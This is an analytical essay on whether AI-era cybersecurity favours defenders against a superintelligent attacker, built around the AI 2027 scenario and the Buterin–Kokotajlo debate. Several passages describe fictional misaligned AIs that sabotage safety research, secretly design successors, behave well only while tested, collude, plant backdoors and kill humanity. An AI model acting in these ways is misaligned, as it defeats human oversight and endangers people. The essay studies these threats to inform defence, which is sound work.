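# Whether mature cybersecurity would favour defenders enough to protect society from a superintelligent attacker

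## What it would mean for defence to win

Computer security is the practice of keeping computers, and the services that run on them, under the control of their owners. Hospitals, power grids, banks and armies depend on software, so whoever takes over their computers can steal from them, spy on them or shut them down. Many specialists have long believed that the *offence-defence balance*, which compares the resources attackers need to succeed with those defenders need to stop them, favours offence. AI has reopened the question, because AI systems can now search software for errors far faster than people can, and both sides can use them. Some people expect the errors to run out eventually, leaving computers safe even from an AI much more intelligent than any human. Others expect such an AI to get in anyway. Much of the disagreement depends on what would count as a win for defence.

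### An invented attack

A hypothetical hospital has three thousand computers. Its staff log in from home through a gateway, a small machine between the internet and the hospital's own network. The gateway's software reserves memory for a 256-character username, but the programmer forgot to make it check the length, so anyone who sends a longer name overwrites adjacent memory. This is a *vulnerability*, or flaw, meaning an error that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner does not allow.

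The attacker buys the same model of gateway, finds the flaw and spends some weeks turning it into an *exploit*, a working way to use it. The exploit is a login request whose extra characters land exactly where the gateway stores its next instructions. The manufacturer doesn't know about the flaw, so it has no fix, which makes the flaw a *zero-day*.

The attacker now has a foothold on the gateway but needs several more steps to reach the patient records. The login program runs in a *sandbox*, a confined environment meant to stop hostile code from reaching the rest of the machine, so the attacker needs a second flaw to get out. Then the attacker waits for an administrator to log in, copies the password and uses it to take over the server that controls who may open what on every computer in the building. This gives the attacker control of the network. Two nights later the attacker encrypts the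 records and asks for money.

Besides the gateway, the hospital's *attack surface*, meaning all the points at which an attacker can reach it, includes its email, its website, its scanners, any employee whom a caller can talk into opening a file, and the firm that services the lifts over a remote connection. An attack through a trusted supplier such as this firm, or through a trusted component or tool, is a *supply-chain attack*. To protect itself, the hospital relies on *defence in depth*, several layers of protection that an attacker must pass one after another.

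A week after the attack, the manufacturer publishes a fix. Other hospitals install it over the following months, since nobody wants to restart a gateway during the working day. In the broad sense, the *patch gap* is the time between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix on the machines that need it, though many specialists measure it only from the fix's release. Once the fix is public, anyone who studies it can work out the flaw and attack hospitals that haven't installed it.

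### Why one flaw seemed to be enough

The traditional case for the attacker is that the hospital must guard every entrance, while the attacker needs only one. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, put numbers on it. He supposed that a product the size of Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester needs on average a billion hours to run into any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army in his spare time, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who protects the British Army's computers, has ten million hours a year at his disposal. With a million bugs to stumble on, Paddy finds about one in his first year. Brian finds 100,000, by Anderson's reckoning, and still has only a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. (Anderson's inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes Brian's position worse.)

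The result holds only if there are very many flaws and the two men find them at random, independently of each other. It still holds if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, because Paddy can recruit a hundred helpers. Anderson saw two possible ways out. A single change, such as a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), might remove a whole class of flaws at once. Or engineers might shrink the *trusted computing base*, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system's security to hold, until they can find every bug in it. He doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make life harder for the application developers whom platform companies want to attract. Cheap AI programming labour might weaken that commercial obstacle.

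The assumption that each side finds weaknesses randomly and independently matters just as much. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagined a strong defending AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and a weak attacking AI that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker wins as soon as one of its thousand lies outside the defender's million, but if the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker has no weakness left to exploit. Anderson's calculation also assumes that each side's effort is fixed, and the odds change if both sides increase their effort.

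### The reply that an attack takes many steps

Practitioners object that a flaw only gets an attacker started. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drew on their work at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin to divide an intrusion into seven stages, which they called a kill chain:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker joins an exploit to a program for remote control.
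3. Delivery: the attacker sends the package, often by email.
4. Exploitation: the exploit runs on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: the attacker plants software that keeps the access open.
6. Command and control: the planted software opens a line back to the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, alters or destroys something.

One working countermeasure at any stage of an intrusion stops it. A zero-day helps the attacker only at the fourth stage, exploitation, and it is wasted if it arrives from a server that the defender already blocks. Hutchins and his colleagues concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage.

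Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, reversed the old saying by arguing that the defender has to notice only one sign of the intruder to begin a response, and that the intruder leaves more signs as they take more machines. He added that this depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which is often not up to the team. Gaynor (2018), in *The worst truism in information security*, argued that defenders don't need to be perfect and are winning as long as breaking in undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth. That test is sensible for thieves, but it is much less reassuring when the attacker wants control of a country, because hardly any cost would deter them.

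The two arguments are compatible. Lohn points out that each campaign has to get past all the defences, but for many goals the attacker needs only one campaign to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has an 80% chance of passing each of the seven stages. One attempt then succeeds about 21% of the time (0.8^7), and ten independent attempts give roughly a 90% chance of at least one success. At 99% per stage, a single attempt succeeds 93% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a failure can reveal the attacker's tools and make the next attempt harder. Even so, layered defences protect much better against an intruder who often makes mistakes than against one who almost never does.

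### What happened in Ireland

A real attack on hospitals in 2021 gives some support to both camps. The consultancy PwC reconstructed it in *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a report for Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. On 18 March an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet sent by email. On 31 March antivirus software on the same computer detected two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use, but it was set only to monitor, so it blocked nothing. From 7 May the intruders moved onto servers and into seven hospitals. One hospital asked its security supplier about the alerts, and the supplier said the risk was low. Another reset 4,500 passwords and contacted the HSE, whose staff wrongly concluded that the problem came from that hospital. At 1 a.m. on 14 May the intruders encrypted the HSE's systems.

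The HSE switched off all its computers, and many staff went back to pen and paper. According to the news site The Stack, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. The hospital that reset its passwords had fought off the intruders, and the Department of Health, which acted on an alert the day before, had mostly done the same. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* quotes a judgement that the HSE would probably have escaped the widespread encryption if it had responded as they did.

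So the signs were there for weeks, as the many-steps reply predicts, but the HSE could not use them. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares the HSE's 57 days to detection with an average of 207, so the HSE was not unusually slow. But PwC also described the gang's methods as relatively well known, and a more careful attacker would have left fewer signs to notice.

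### Today, the transition and the endgame

Ireland's case is evidence about the current, or at least recent, balance between attack and defence, with human attackers, partly monitored networks and a backlog of unpatched machines. It is weaker evidence about the balance once AI does most of the work of finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

First there may be a fast transition, in which AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects this period to be bad. He writes that five years ago, ten months passed between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first confirmed use in an attack. That gap is now three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to patch. Because the three hours is the time to the first attack anywhere, a typical organisation is not necessarily exposed to every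 attacker for all 243 days, but it can no longer count on patching before the attacks begin.

The *endgame* is the settled state reached once attackers and defenders have had mature AI tools long enough to use them fully. It is *defence-dominant* if defenders can stop attackers of similar ability at a cost they can bear. Healey compares the transition to a forest fire that clears away old software and lets a new ecosystem grow, with all its vulnerabilities found and patched. He calls a future under AI-run defences speculative and expects them to leave much unprotected, including medical devices, old hospital hardware, satellites and home routers.

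People can easily argue past each other about whether defence wins, because the question can refer to the eventual outcome or to the period before it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, claims that cybersecurity will end in the defender's favour. A terrible year of break-ins in 2026 does not refute that claim, but even if it is true, it does not help a society that loses control before then.

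### Better tools, or a better attacker

"AI attacker" can also mean two very different things. The milder sense is a human or an AI agent of roughly expert ability with better tools. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* recounts a report by the AI company Anthropic that its engineers, without formal security training, could ask its model Mythos to find a way into a program overnight and have a complete exploit by morning. Defenders such as hospitals can use these tools too, so the question is which side gains more from them. Lohn thinks defenders have some real advantages, because they choose how their own networks work and can run large AI models on their own hardware, while an intruder must use the victim's machines or risk detection by sending data in and out. But he also reports the common view that the best attackers will breach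 any target given enough time. That would imply that expert AI attackers often beat expert AI defenders, unless defenders fix most of the flaws first or design them out.

In the stronger sense, the attacker is a *superintelligent adversary*, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work and seeks to overpower them. If it also exceeds the defenders' own AI, equal access to tools no longer helps. The flaws that matter are then those only the attacker can find, and defenders who have fixed every flaw they know about cannot tell how many remain.

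Any protection that does not depend on outthinking the attacker still helps. Lohn lists several hard limits. Nobody can guess a random password faster than the available computing power allows, or copy data out faster than the connection carries it. No intelligence can directly break a program that has passed *formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its *specification*, a precise written statement of what it must and must not do. The proof rests on assumptions, for instance that the hardware works as described, and Lohn thinks a superintelligence would more likely undermine the assumptions than overcome the limits themselves.

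### How much protection is enough

"Protecting society" could mean any of the following, from the most demanding to the least:

1. No critical system is ever breached. Hospitals, power grids, weapons and the like keep every attacker out, permanently.
2. Breaches stay local and recoverable. Attackers sometimes get in, but the damage does not spread far and the victim can restore its services.
3. An attacker cannot disable enough at once to take control. There may be large and even lethal failures, but the government, the army and the basic supply of food, water and power keep working well enough for people to resist.

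Ireland's defences failed the first standard and did badly on the second. One spreadsheet led to a national shutdown, and according to the Comptroller and Auditor General, restoring service took 130 days, compared with an average of 70. Even that recovery depended on the gang releasing the decryption key after six days. PwC thought that without the key, recovery would very likely have taken considerably longer, with significant loss of data. The country was never in danger of failing the third standard. Soldiers helped organise the recovery, and the High Court barred publication of the stolen data.

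Meeting the weaker standards depends less on software and more on everything around it. Offline backups, manual controls and paper ballots limit the damage however clever the attacker is, which is why Lohn counts resilience among the defender's advantages. He also describes how societies lose resilience. When thousands of organisations rely on the same component, one flaw can expose them all, so breaches that look local may happen at the same time. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines, though no attacker was involved. And if AI replaces manual operation, people can't take over when it fails, as in Lohn's example of a self-driving car with no steering wheel.

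Whether defenders can reach any of these standards against a superintelligent adversary comes down to three questions:

1. Can defenders remove the flaws from the systems that matter? This depends on how many there are, whether attackers and defenders find the same ones, and how much software engineers can prove correct.
2. Do the fixes arrive in time? A repair protects nobody until it is running on the machines that need it, and the hospital's old scanner may never get one.
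3. Would that be enough? Flawless software still runs on physical hardware, answers to people whom an attacker can deceive or bribe, and may come to depend on defensive AI that an attacker could turn against its owners.

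## The dispute over the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. In one of its two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone. Buterin's reply to that ending was his first long argument that cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders. The exchange is unusually useful because Buterin accepted, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent adversary exists, so the two sides could argue about whether anyone could stop it.

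### How the AI takes over

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has built Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times the speed of human thought. Agent-4 is *misaligned*, which means that its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work and ask the company to shelve it. A joint committee of company and government votes 6–4 to keep using it, because DeepCent is only two months behind. The rest follows from that vote:

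- **November 2027.** Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins over the committee with impressive results and ordinary lobbying.
- **2028.** Agent-5 now far exceeds the best humans in every field. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries put AI in charge of their rearmament, and by the end of the year the new factories make a million robots a month.
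- **2029.** The two AIs propose a peace under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe that it will serve both countries. It actually serves the goals of the AIs that designed it, and it has no rival.
- **Mid-2030.** Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have quietly infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

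Hacking plays a small part in the scenario. Agent-4 doesn't need to break into OpenBrain's computers because OpenBrain has put it in charge of cybersecurity. Ministries and armies invite Agent-5 in. AI 2027 says Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but that people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps building trust instead. Arguments about software therefore have limited force against the scenario as written.

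AI 2027 does not insist on the details of its scenario. It compares writing the scenario to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It still gives a specific plot, because its writers would have learned less from just saying that the AI finds some way to win.

### What Buterin accepts and what he disputes

Buterin responded in July 2025 with an essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but his objection is that only the leading AI gets stronger in the scenario. Cancer and ageing are cured by 2029, yet everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. He reasons that if the world's strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

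Buterin starts with the scenario's bioweapon. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. The combined factor is 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. These are rough guesses, and the defences fail if the attacker can switch off the filters and sensors over the internet. The biological argument therefore depends on cybersecurity, whose endgame Buterin claims is "very defense-favoring". He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among very smart people in the field.

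### Why Buterin expects secure software

One reason is that careful programmers make fewer mistakes than they used to. Buterin's chart shows bugs per thousand lines of code falling for teams that use the best security techniques, and he extrapolates the trend. The numbers are very weak evidence because they come from a literature survey by GPT Deep Research, a chatbot tool that searches the web and writes reports. Chatbots misread sources and sometimes invent them, and even an accurate survey would combine studies that may have counted bugs differently. The total number of bugs also may not fall with the rate. If the rate drops tenfold while programs grow tenfold, the attacker has as many bugs to choose from as before. And researchers can count only the bugs that have been found, while a superintelligent attacker would look for undiscovered ones. The chart is at most evidence that careful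 engineering helps, and Buterin's argument depends little on it.

Buterin also points to better isolation. Consumer devices increasingly confine programs in sandboxes, and engineers have been reducing the amount of code that everything else must trust. This is the smaller trusted computing base that Anderson hoped for in 2001. It is a sounder reason than the chart, since a small program is much easier to check than a large one. But the sandbox is also software running on a chip, and in the invented hospital attack the intruder needed only one more flaw to get out. Isolation protects against a superintelligence only if the small trusted part, including the hardware, is close to perfect. Buterin accepts this. He wants manufacturers to design the production of critical chips so that the chips can be inspected later, and he cites IRIS, an existing effort to make hardware easier to verify, as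 a starting point.

Buterin's argument rests mostly on what developers will do with AI. He concedes that an attacker will find lots of bugs if no one else has a superintelligent bug-finder. But if equally good tools are openly available, a developer can run them automatically on every change to a program and fix whatever they find before releasing it. An attacker who later runs the same tool on the finished product will find nothing. The developer moves first, an advantage Brian didn't have over Paddy in Anderson's story.

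Such tools already work, and their capabilities are spreading. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that in 2025, seven teams in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 54 new vulnerabilities with four hours of computing. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results for Mythos with smaller and cheaper models.

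Open tools may not keep up with the best ones. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* cites a test by British and American government institutes, published in July 2026, of how well AI models can attack software. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2%, while the main closed American models averaged 76.2%. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's offensive skills, so the gap overstates how far behind open models have to be. Developers with enough money can also pay for closed models. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that small organisations, local governments and volunteer maintainers may lack the tools or the expertise to use them, and that attackers can move across all these weak targets while each defender has to make its own messy systems work. Software that its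 developers have abandoned has nobody to run bug-finding tools on it.

The premise that mature cybersecurity favours defenders holds for a well-funded developer whose tools match the attacker's. No developer in AI 2027 has such tools, because the attacker is better at finding bugs than anyone else in the world.

Buterin expects two sorts of bugs to survive even when developers have excellent tools. Some will arise because people often can't state exactly what they want from a program, and others because companies will use cheap programming to add features wherever security isn't vital. He thinks neither problem arises when the question is whether an attacker can gain *root access* (full control) to "the thing keeping us alive".

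A security specification has to define who counts as an attacker, which is difficult because attackers can act as authorised users. The hospital intruder took over the central server with an administrator's real password, and Agent-5 in AI 2027 had its supervisors' permission for most of what it did. Our survival also depends on more than a single program, as the attack on Ireland's hospitals showed.

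Buterin has since conceded much of this. In September 2026, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he said that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. He also said that teams can no longer verify only the parts they consider critical, and should use AI to verify the whole program. This preserves his conclusion, but verifying a whole program is far more work than verifying its critical parts.

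### An AI that cannot write secure code

To readers who doubt that secure code is possible, Buterin replies that defenders could have it if superintelligence is as powerful as AI 2027 assumes. The scenario describes a hundred million copies of a wildly superintelligent AI, each thinking 2,400 times faster than a human. If all of them together can't produce secure code, he argues, then superintelligence is far less powerful than the scenario assumes.

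The amount of work those copies could do favours the defender. In a year they would do as much thinking as 240 billion people, which comes to about two million times the billion hours that Anderson's tester needed, on average, to find any particular bug. Testing on this scale would find practically every bug of the kind Anderson described, leaving Paddy none to exploit.

The argument still has two gaps. The first is that breaking into systems and keeping everyone out of them take different skills. An AI might be able to break nearly any existing system without being able to build an unbreakable one, so its failure to build one would be little evidence of how well it can attack. This gap is narrower than it looks, though, because the defender only needs code that an attacker of similar ability can't break, and an AI can attack its own code extensively before release.

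The wider gap is between an AI's ability to secure its victims' software and its willingness to do so. Consensus-1 could presumably write excellent software for every hospital and power station, but it would have no reason to make that software secure against itself. The dilemma counts against the view that a superintelligence can by definition break into everything, but defenders would get secure code only if an AI about as capable as the attacker worked for them and they could trust it.

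Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doesn't expect such a rival to exist, because he thinks power will already be too concentrated.

### Survival without a clean victory

Buterin never claims that secure software would be sufficient. He writes that his countermeasures depend on three preconditions:

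1. Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, including protection against diseases and drones, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack the defences of every other country or city and disable them immediately.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control the world's information so thoroughly that nobody wants to work on defence.

The precondition about hacking allows some cities to lose their defences as long as others keep theirs, so it demands much less than flawless security. It is close to the least demanding standard of protection, which is that an attacker cannot disable enough defences at once to take control. It is most likely to fail through the shared components that worry Lohn, for instance if most cities buy their filters and sensors from the same two suppliers.

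Buterin thinks governments might lose local control by getting lazy and all depending on one contractor such as Palantir, or might keep it by combining local development with open-source technology. He also hopes for a more fragmented internet and for personal AI assistants, loyal to their users, that help people resist manipulation. If there isn't time to equip everybody, he would settle for equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. He thinks their assistants could work even if they were slightly less intelligent than the AI trying to persuade their users. Kokotajlo asks where such assistants would come from. In his scenario OpenBrain has no American rival with a trustworthy AI of nearly the same ability, DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese product anyway.

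Buterin thinks even an incomplete defence might prevent an attack. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail should discourage it from trying. The plot of AI 2027 partly supports him. Agent-5 forgoes a coup that might not work, and Consensus-1 waits unusually long before its betrayal because it wants to be sure of success. But both use the wait to make success more likely. Deterrence of this kind delays an attack, which helps the defenders only if they use the time better than the AI does.

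Buterin's argument is also weaker for an AI that expects to lose everything by waiting. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, includes two AIs in that position. They put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, but they still try to push the world into war because a stronger rival is about to leave them behind. They offer a deal only after the war fails to spread. A fictional scenario isn't evidence of how real AIs would behave, but this one shows that Buterin's argument depends on the AI having a comfortable future to protect.

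### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, was one of several people who answered Buterin in the comments beneath Kokotajlo's repost. He thought that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any we can come up with, so rebutting methods one by one achieves little. This is a fair warning about prediction, but it gives no reason to think that every defence has a weakness. His other objection is more damaging. In the scenario, all the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. They could fail to invent a defence that stood in their way, or supply a poor version of it. He added that more AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

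Tom Davidson, another researcher, wondered whether an AI could hold back like this without being detected. OpenBrain's employees could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for their own fifty. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the employees would have reason to suspect it and could train it to stop holding back.

Kokotajlo replied with an analogy. Outside experts could list reforms that OpenAI should make to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and quite plausibly OpenAI would be carrying out none of the top ten. Few people would take that as proof of evil intent, because there are always more ordinary explanations. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objected that employees have far more influence over their own AI than a few campaigners have over a company. Kokotajlo granted this for a company in which everyone distrusts the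 AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust it and whose few worried employees can't convince them.

Software may be an easier case than vaccines or air filters, because a fairly simple program can check a formal proof, so defenders don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, expected a superintelligence to get around this by exploiting bugs in the proof-checker or by misleading people about what the verified tool does. Both dangers are real, but inspecting the checker and the specification is more manageable than inspecting everything the AI has written.

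Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, doubted that people would build the defences beforehand. He hadn't yet read Buterin's essay and was repeating a general challenge. If defensive AI should always stay ahead of destructive AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of psychosis caused by chatbots, and why didn't someone build it before the first cases? He added that even after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in rapid defences.

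Two examples are too few to show how things usually go, and bug-finding looks like an exception. The same tool works for attackers and defenders, and companies have good commercial reasons to buy it, so defenders have had it from early on. But they are slow to install the fixes. Healey's figure is 243 days to apply an average patch, which is what Yudkowsky, given his pessimism, would expect.

### Whether a six-month lead is enough

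Even if a trustworthy AI exists, Kokotajlo thinks that a six-month lag behind the hostile one is probably too long when AI is rapidly improving itself. The hostile AI might think of a strategy that the trustworthy one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would feel better with several American companies within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that.

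Davidson replied that broad physical infrastructure takes years to build, and so would an AI takeover, which makes a six-month delay seem tolerable. The dates in AI 2027 support him. Agent-5 appears in November 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so a rival six months behind would have its own equivalent about two years before the attack. But AI 2027 also says that by mid-2028 the Agent-5 copies have lived through a century of their own time in six months. Such a head start could easily be decisive in hacking, which needs no factories. Davidson's point is much stronger for the robots and weapons that an AI would need afterwards to hold on to power.

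In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin said that the value of a lead also depends on how AI improves. If every AI's ability grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. For example, if ability doubles every six months, a follower six months behind always has half the leader's score. If ability grows faster than exponentially, the ratio increases, and after a sudden leap the leader may be able to take over before anyone else makes the same discovery.

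AI 2027 describes accelerating growth. Buterin accepts that for the sake of argument, but his case also relies on the second-strongest AI staying close to the strongest, and he never explains why it would. He does recognise that he needs this assumption, since he writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore opposes a race to build a single dominant AI, even a well-meaning one, and wants the technology to spread. Kokotajlo agrees that building one dominant AI is not the only path and that blanket hostility to open-source AI is risky.

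### Deals among AIs, and with people

Having several AIs near the frontier would do little to help defenders if all the AIs were hostile. Finnveden thinks that misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils, as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027. Such collusion would also undermine ordinary security work. A hospital might have one AI write its software and another check it, but it would learn nothing from the check if the two were colluding.

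Davidson asked why the AIs would collude with each other rather than with a group of humans. A single defector could report all the others. Humans can also back their promises with legal institutions they mean to uphold, while an AI planning to break the law and seize power gives its partners less reason to believe its promises.

Finnveden supports offering such deals, but he doesn't think they reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a credible offer of a large share of future resources would avert one, he puts the chance that people make it below half. He also expects AIs to become so capable that humans couldn't judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. Davidson answered that some AIs might be satisfied with much less, which a few people could offer without the agreement of all humanity. Ruthenis thought no deal could be genuine, since people couldn't enforce it once the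 superintelligence stopped needing them.

Nobody in this exchange had evidence about how such AIs would behave, so a defender shouldn't plan on either outcome. For software, defenders need only one very capable bug-finder that reports honestly. A company could test a tool's honesty by planting flaws in its own code and seeing whether the tool reports them. But AI 2027 describes an AI, Agent-4, that recognises when its makers are testing it and behaves well until they finish.

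### What a secure power grid cannot stop

Kokotajlo accepts that Buterin's measures could prevent a sudden and total victory for the AI, but denies that they would stop it from winning the war. Even if France's power grid and networks resisted every hacking attempt, France would still have to defeat Consensus-1's military, a huge force of robots and drones built in both the United States and China.

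Finnveden pointed out that local control of physical security was supposed to deal with this, because there might then be no single military under Consensus-1, even within the United States. He was still sceptical, since AI-run police forces would be unlikely to match the national military. The government could divide the military among AIs from several companies, but these might all be misaligned and collude. Kokotajlo thought that the United States could build up its forces so that they would survive betrayal by every OpenBrain AI, but predicted that it wouldn't. Doing so would slow it down against China, its leaders had already decided that the AI was safe, and the AI would be superb at lobbying them.

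This reply is the hardest for Buterin to answer by appealing to better software. Computer security can't do much for owners who give away control of their machines, and in the scenario the American military installs Agent-5 voluntarily, without being hacked.

This dispute reflects a broader disagreement about defence. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep", meaning to protect potential victims rather than hunt down every attacker, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system. Kokotajlo also prefers protection where it is feasible, but he notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than dressing everyone in body armour, and he thinks superintelligence is a similar case. In his view, the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be trustworthy, whatever other defences we have.

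### What has changed since 2025

Buterin still holds his main claim. In September 2026 the investor and AI-risk commentator Liron Shapira predicted that AI would undermine Bitcoin's security and halve its price within two years. Buterin answered that cybersecurity is "naturally defense-favoring" once people get organised. He said that, with about 90% of his net worth in cryptocurrency, he was basically taking the opposite bet already, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Could Crash Bitcoin by 50%*. His holdings show that he is sincere, but they also give him a motive to believe the claim. A bet on Bitcoin's price over two years is also a poor guide to defenders' odds against a superintelligence.

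Buterin now puts more weight on the transition, which he calls the main challenge. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that he put about $40 million into research on secure hardware and systems. Bankless (2026) reported that he published an essay in May 2026 in favour of AI-assisted formal verification. He also supported Moonshot's decision to leave advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its newer model, Kimi 3.1. In a post quoted by iProUP, he wrote that the world needs as much time as possible to review old code and verify new code before the strongest attacks arrive. Seeking more time makes sense given how slowly people install fixes. But leaving out hacking skills is somewhat at odds with his 2025 argument that developers win because excellent bug-finders are available to all, since finding a flaw takes much the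 same skill whether one means to exploit it or repair it.

A newer worry is that AI could break the cryptography that secure programs rely on. In September Buterin called the chance that AI breaks hash functions, which produce the digital fingerprints that Bitcoin relies on, "tiny". *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported that in October Buterin warned that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and encrypted communications. Both statements can be true, because hash functions are only one part of cryptography. But if AI becomes good enough at mathematics to prove complicated programs secure, it may also find faster ways to break cryptography, and a program can meet its specification perfectly while relying on cryptography that has been broken.

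The AI 2027 team have also revised their account. They say that when they published, 2027 was their most likely year for superhuman AI, not their median forecast. In the follow-up scenario from AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, and one of them, Elaris Labs, builds a trustworthy AI. This is the condition that Buterin's argument needs. OpenBrain's Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, allies with the leading Chinese AI, and persuades more than a dozen countries to use it. The American government gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power, and the trustworthy AI catches up. The three AIs then strike a bargain that leaves humanity with the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

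Humanity survives in this version, but not because of good cybersecurity. Agent-4 hides backdoors in any military software it can reach, including that of countries that refused to put it in charge of their weapons, and only the nuclear command systems resist it. The scenario's author comments that a hostile AI can concentrate on whichever critical domain favours the attacker. He thinks the two misaligned AIs would have taken over if they had had more time. He also admits he is more optimistic than his colleagues about making AI trustworthy.

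Kokotajlo liked the scenario, though he found the final treaty a bit too quick and too hopeful. He said he hadn't thought carefully before about how two misaligned AIs might cooperate after such a theft, and he admitted a flaw in the happier ending of AI 2027, where Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a fight. In these comments he didn't revisit the view he gave in reply to Buterin, that offence generally beats defence where AI is concerned.

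## A model of what happens when both sides get better

Kokotajlo thinks that offence generally beats defence where AI is concerned, while Buterin thinks that defence wins in the end. Each could be right about a different period if the balance depends on how much effort the two sides put in. Earlier writers on war had often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, $6 million would just overcome $2 million. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that the ratio can change a great deal as both budgets grow, and explained why.

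A simple example is a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker can go around it. A defender who doubles the spending to close the gap therefore gets much more than twice the protection. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

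### Why attackers gain first

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the same reasoning to zero-days. In their model a program has a fixed number of flaws, N, and the attacker and the defender both look for them at random. They measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed:

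zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, and neither side can find more than N flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides always make the same effort. If each finds one flaw, they have almost certainly found different ones, and the attacker can expect 0.99 zero-days. If each finds 50, the defender has also found about half of the attacker's flaws, which leaves 25 zero-days. At 90 each, the attacker has nine, and at 100 it has none. More effort on both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

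The result assumes that the number of flaws is finite and that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has fixed it. If the supply of flaws were unlimited, the defender could keep fixing them without reducing the share that remains. And if attackers could still use the flaws that defenders had found, perhaps because hospitals were slow to install the fixes, finding them would not protect anyone.

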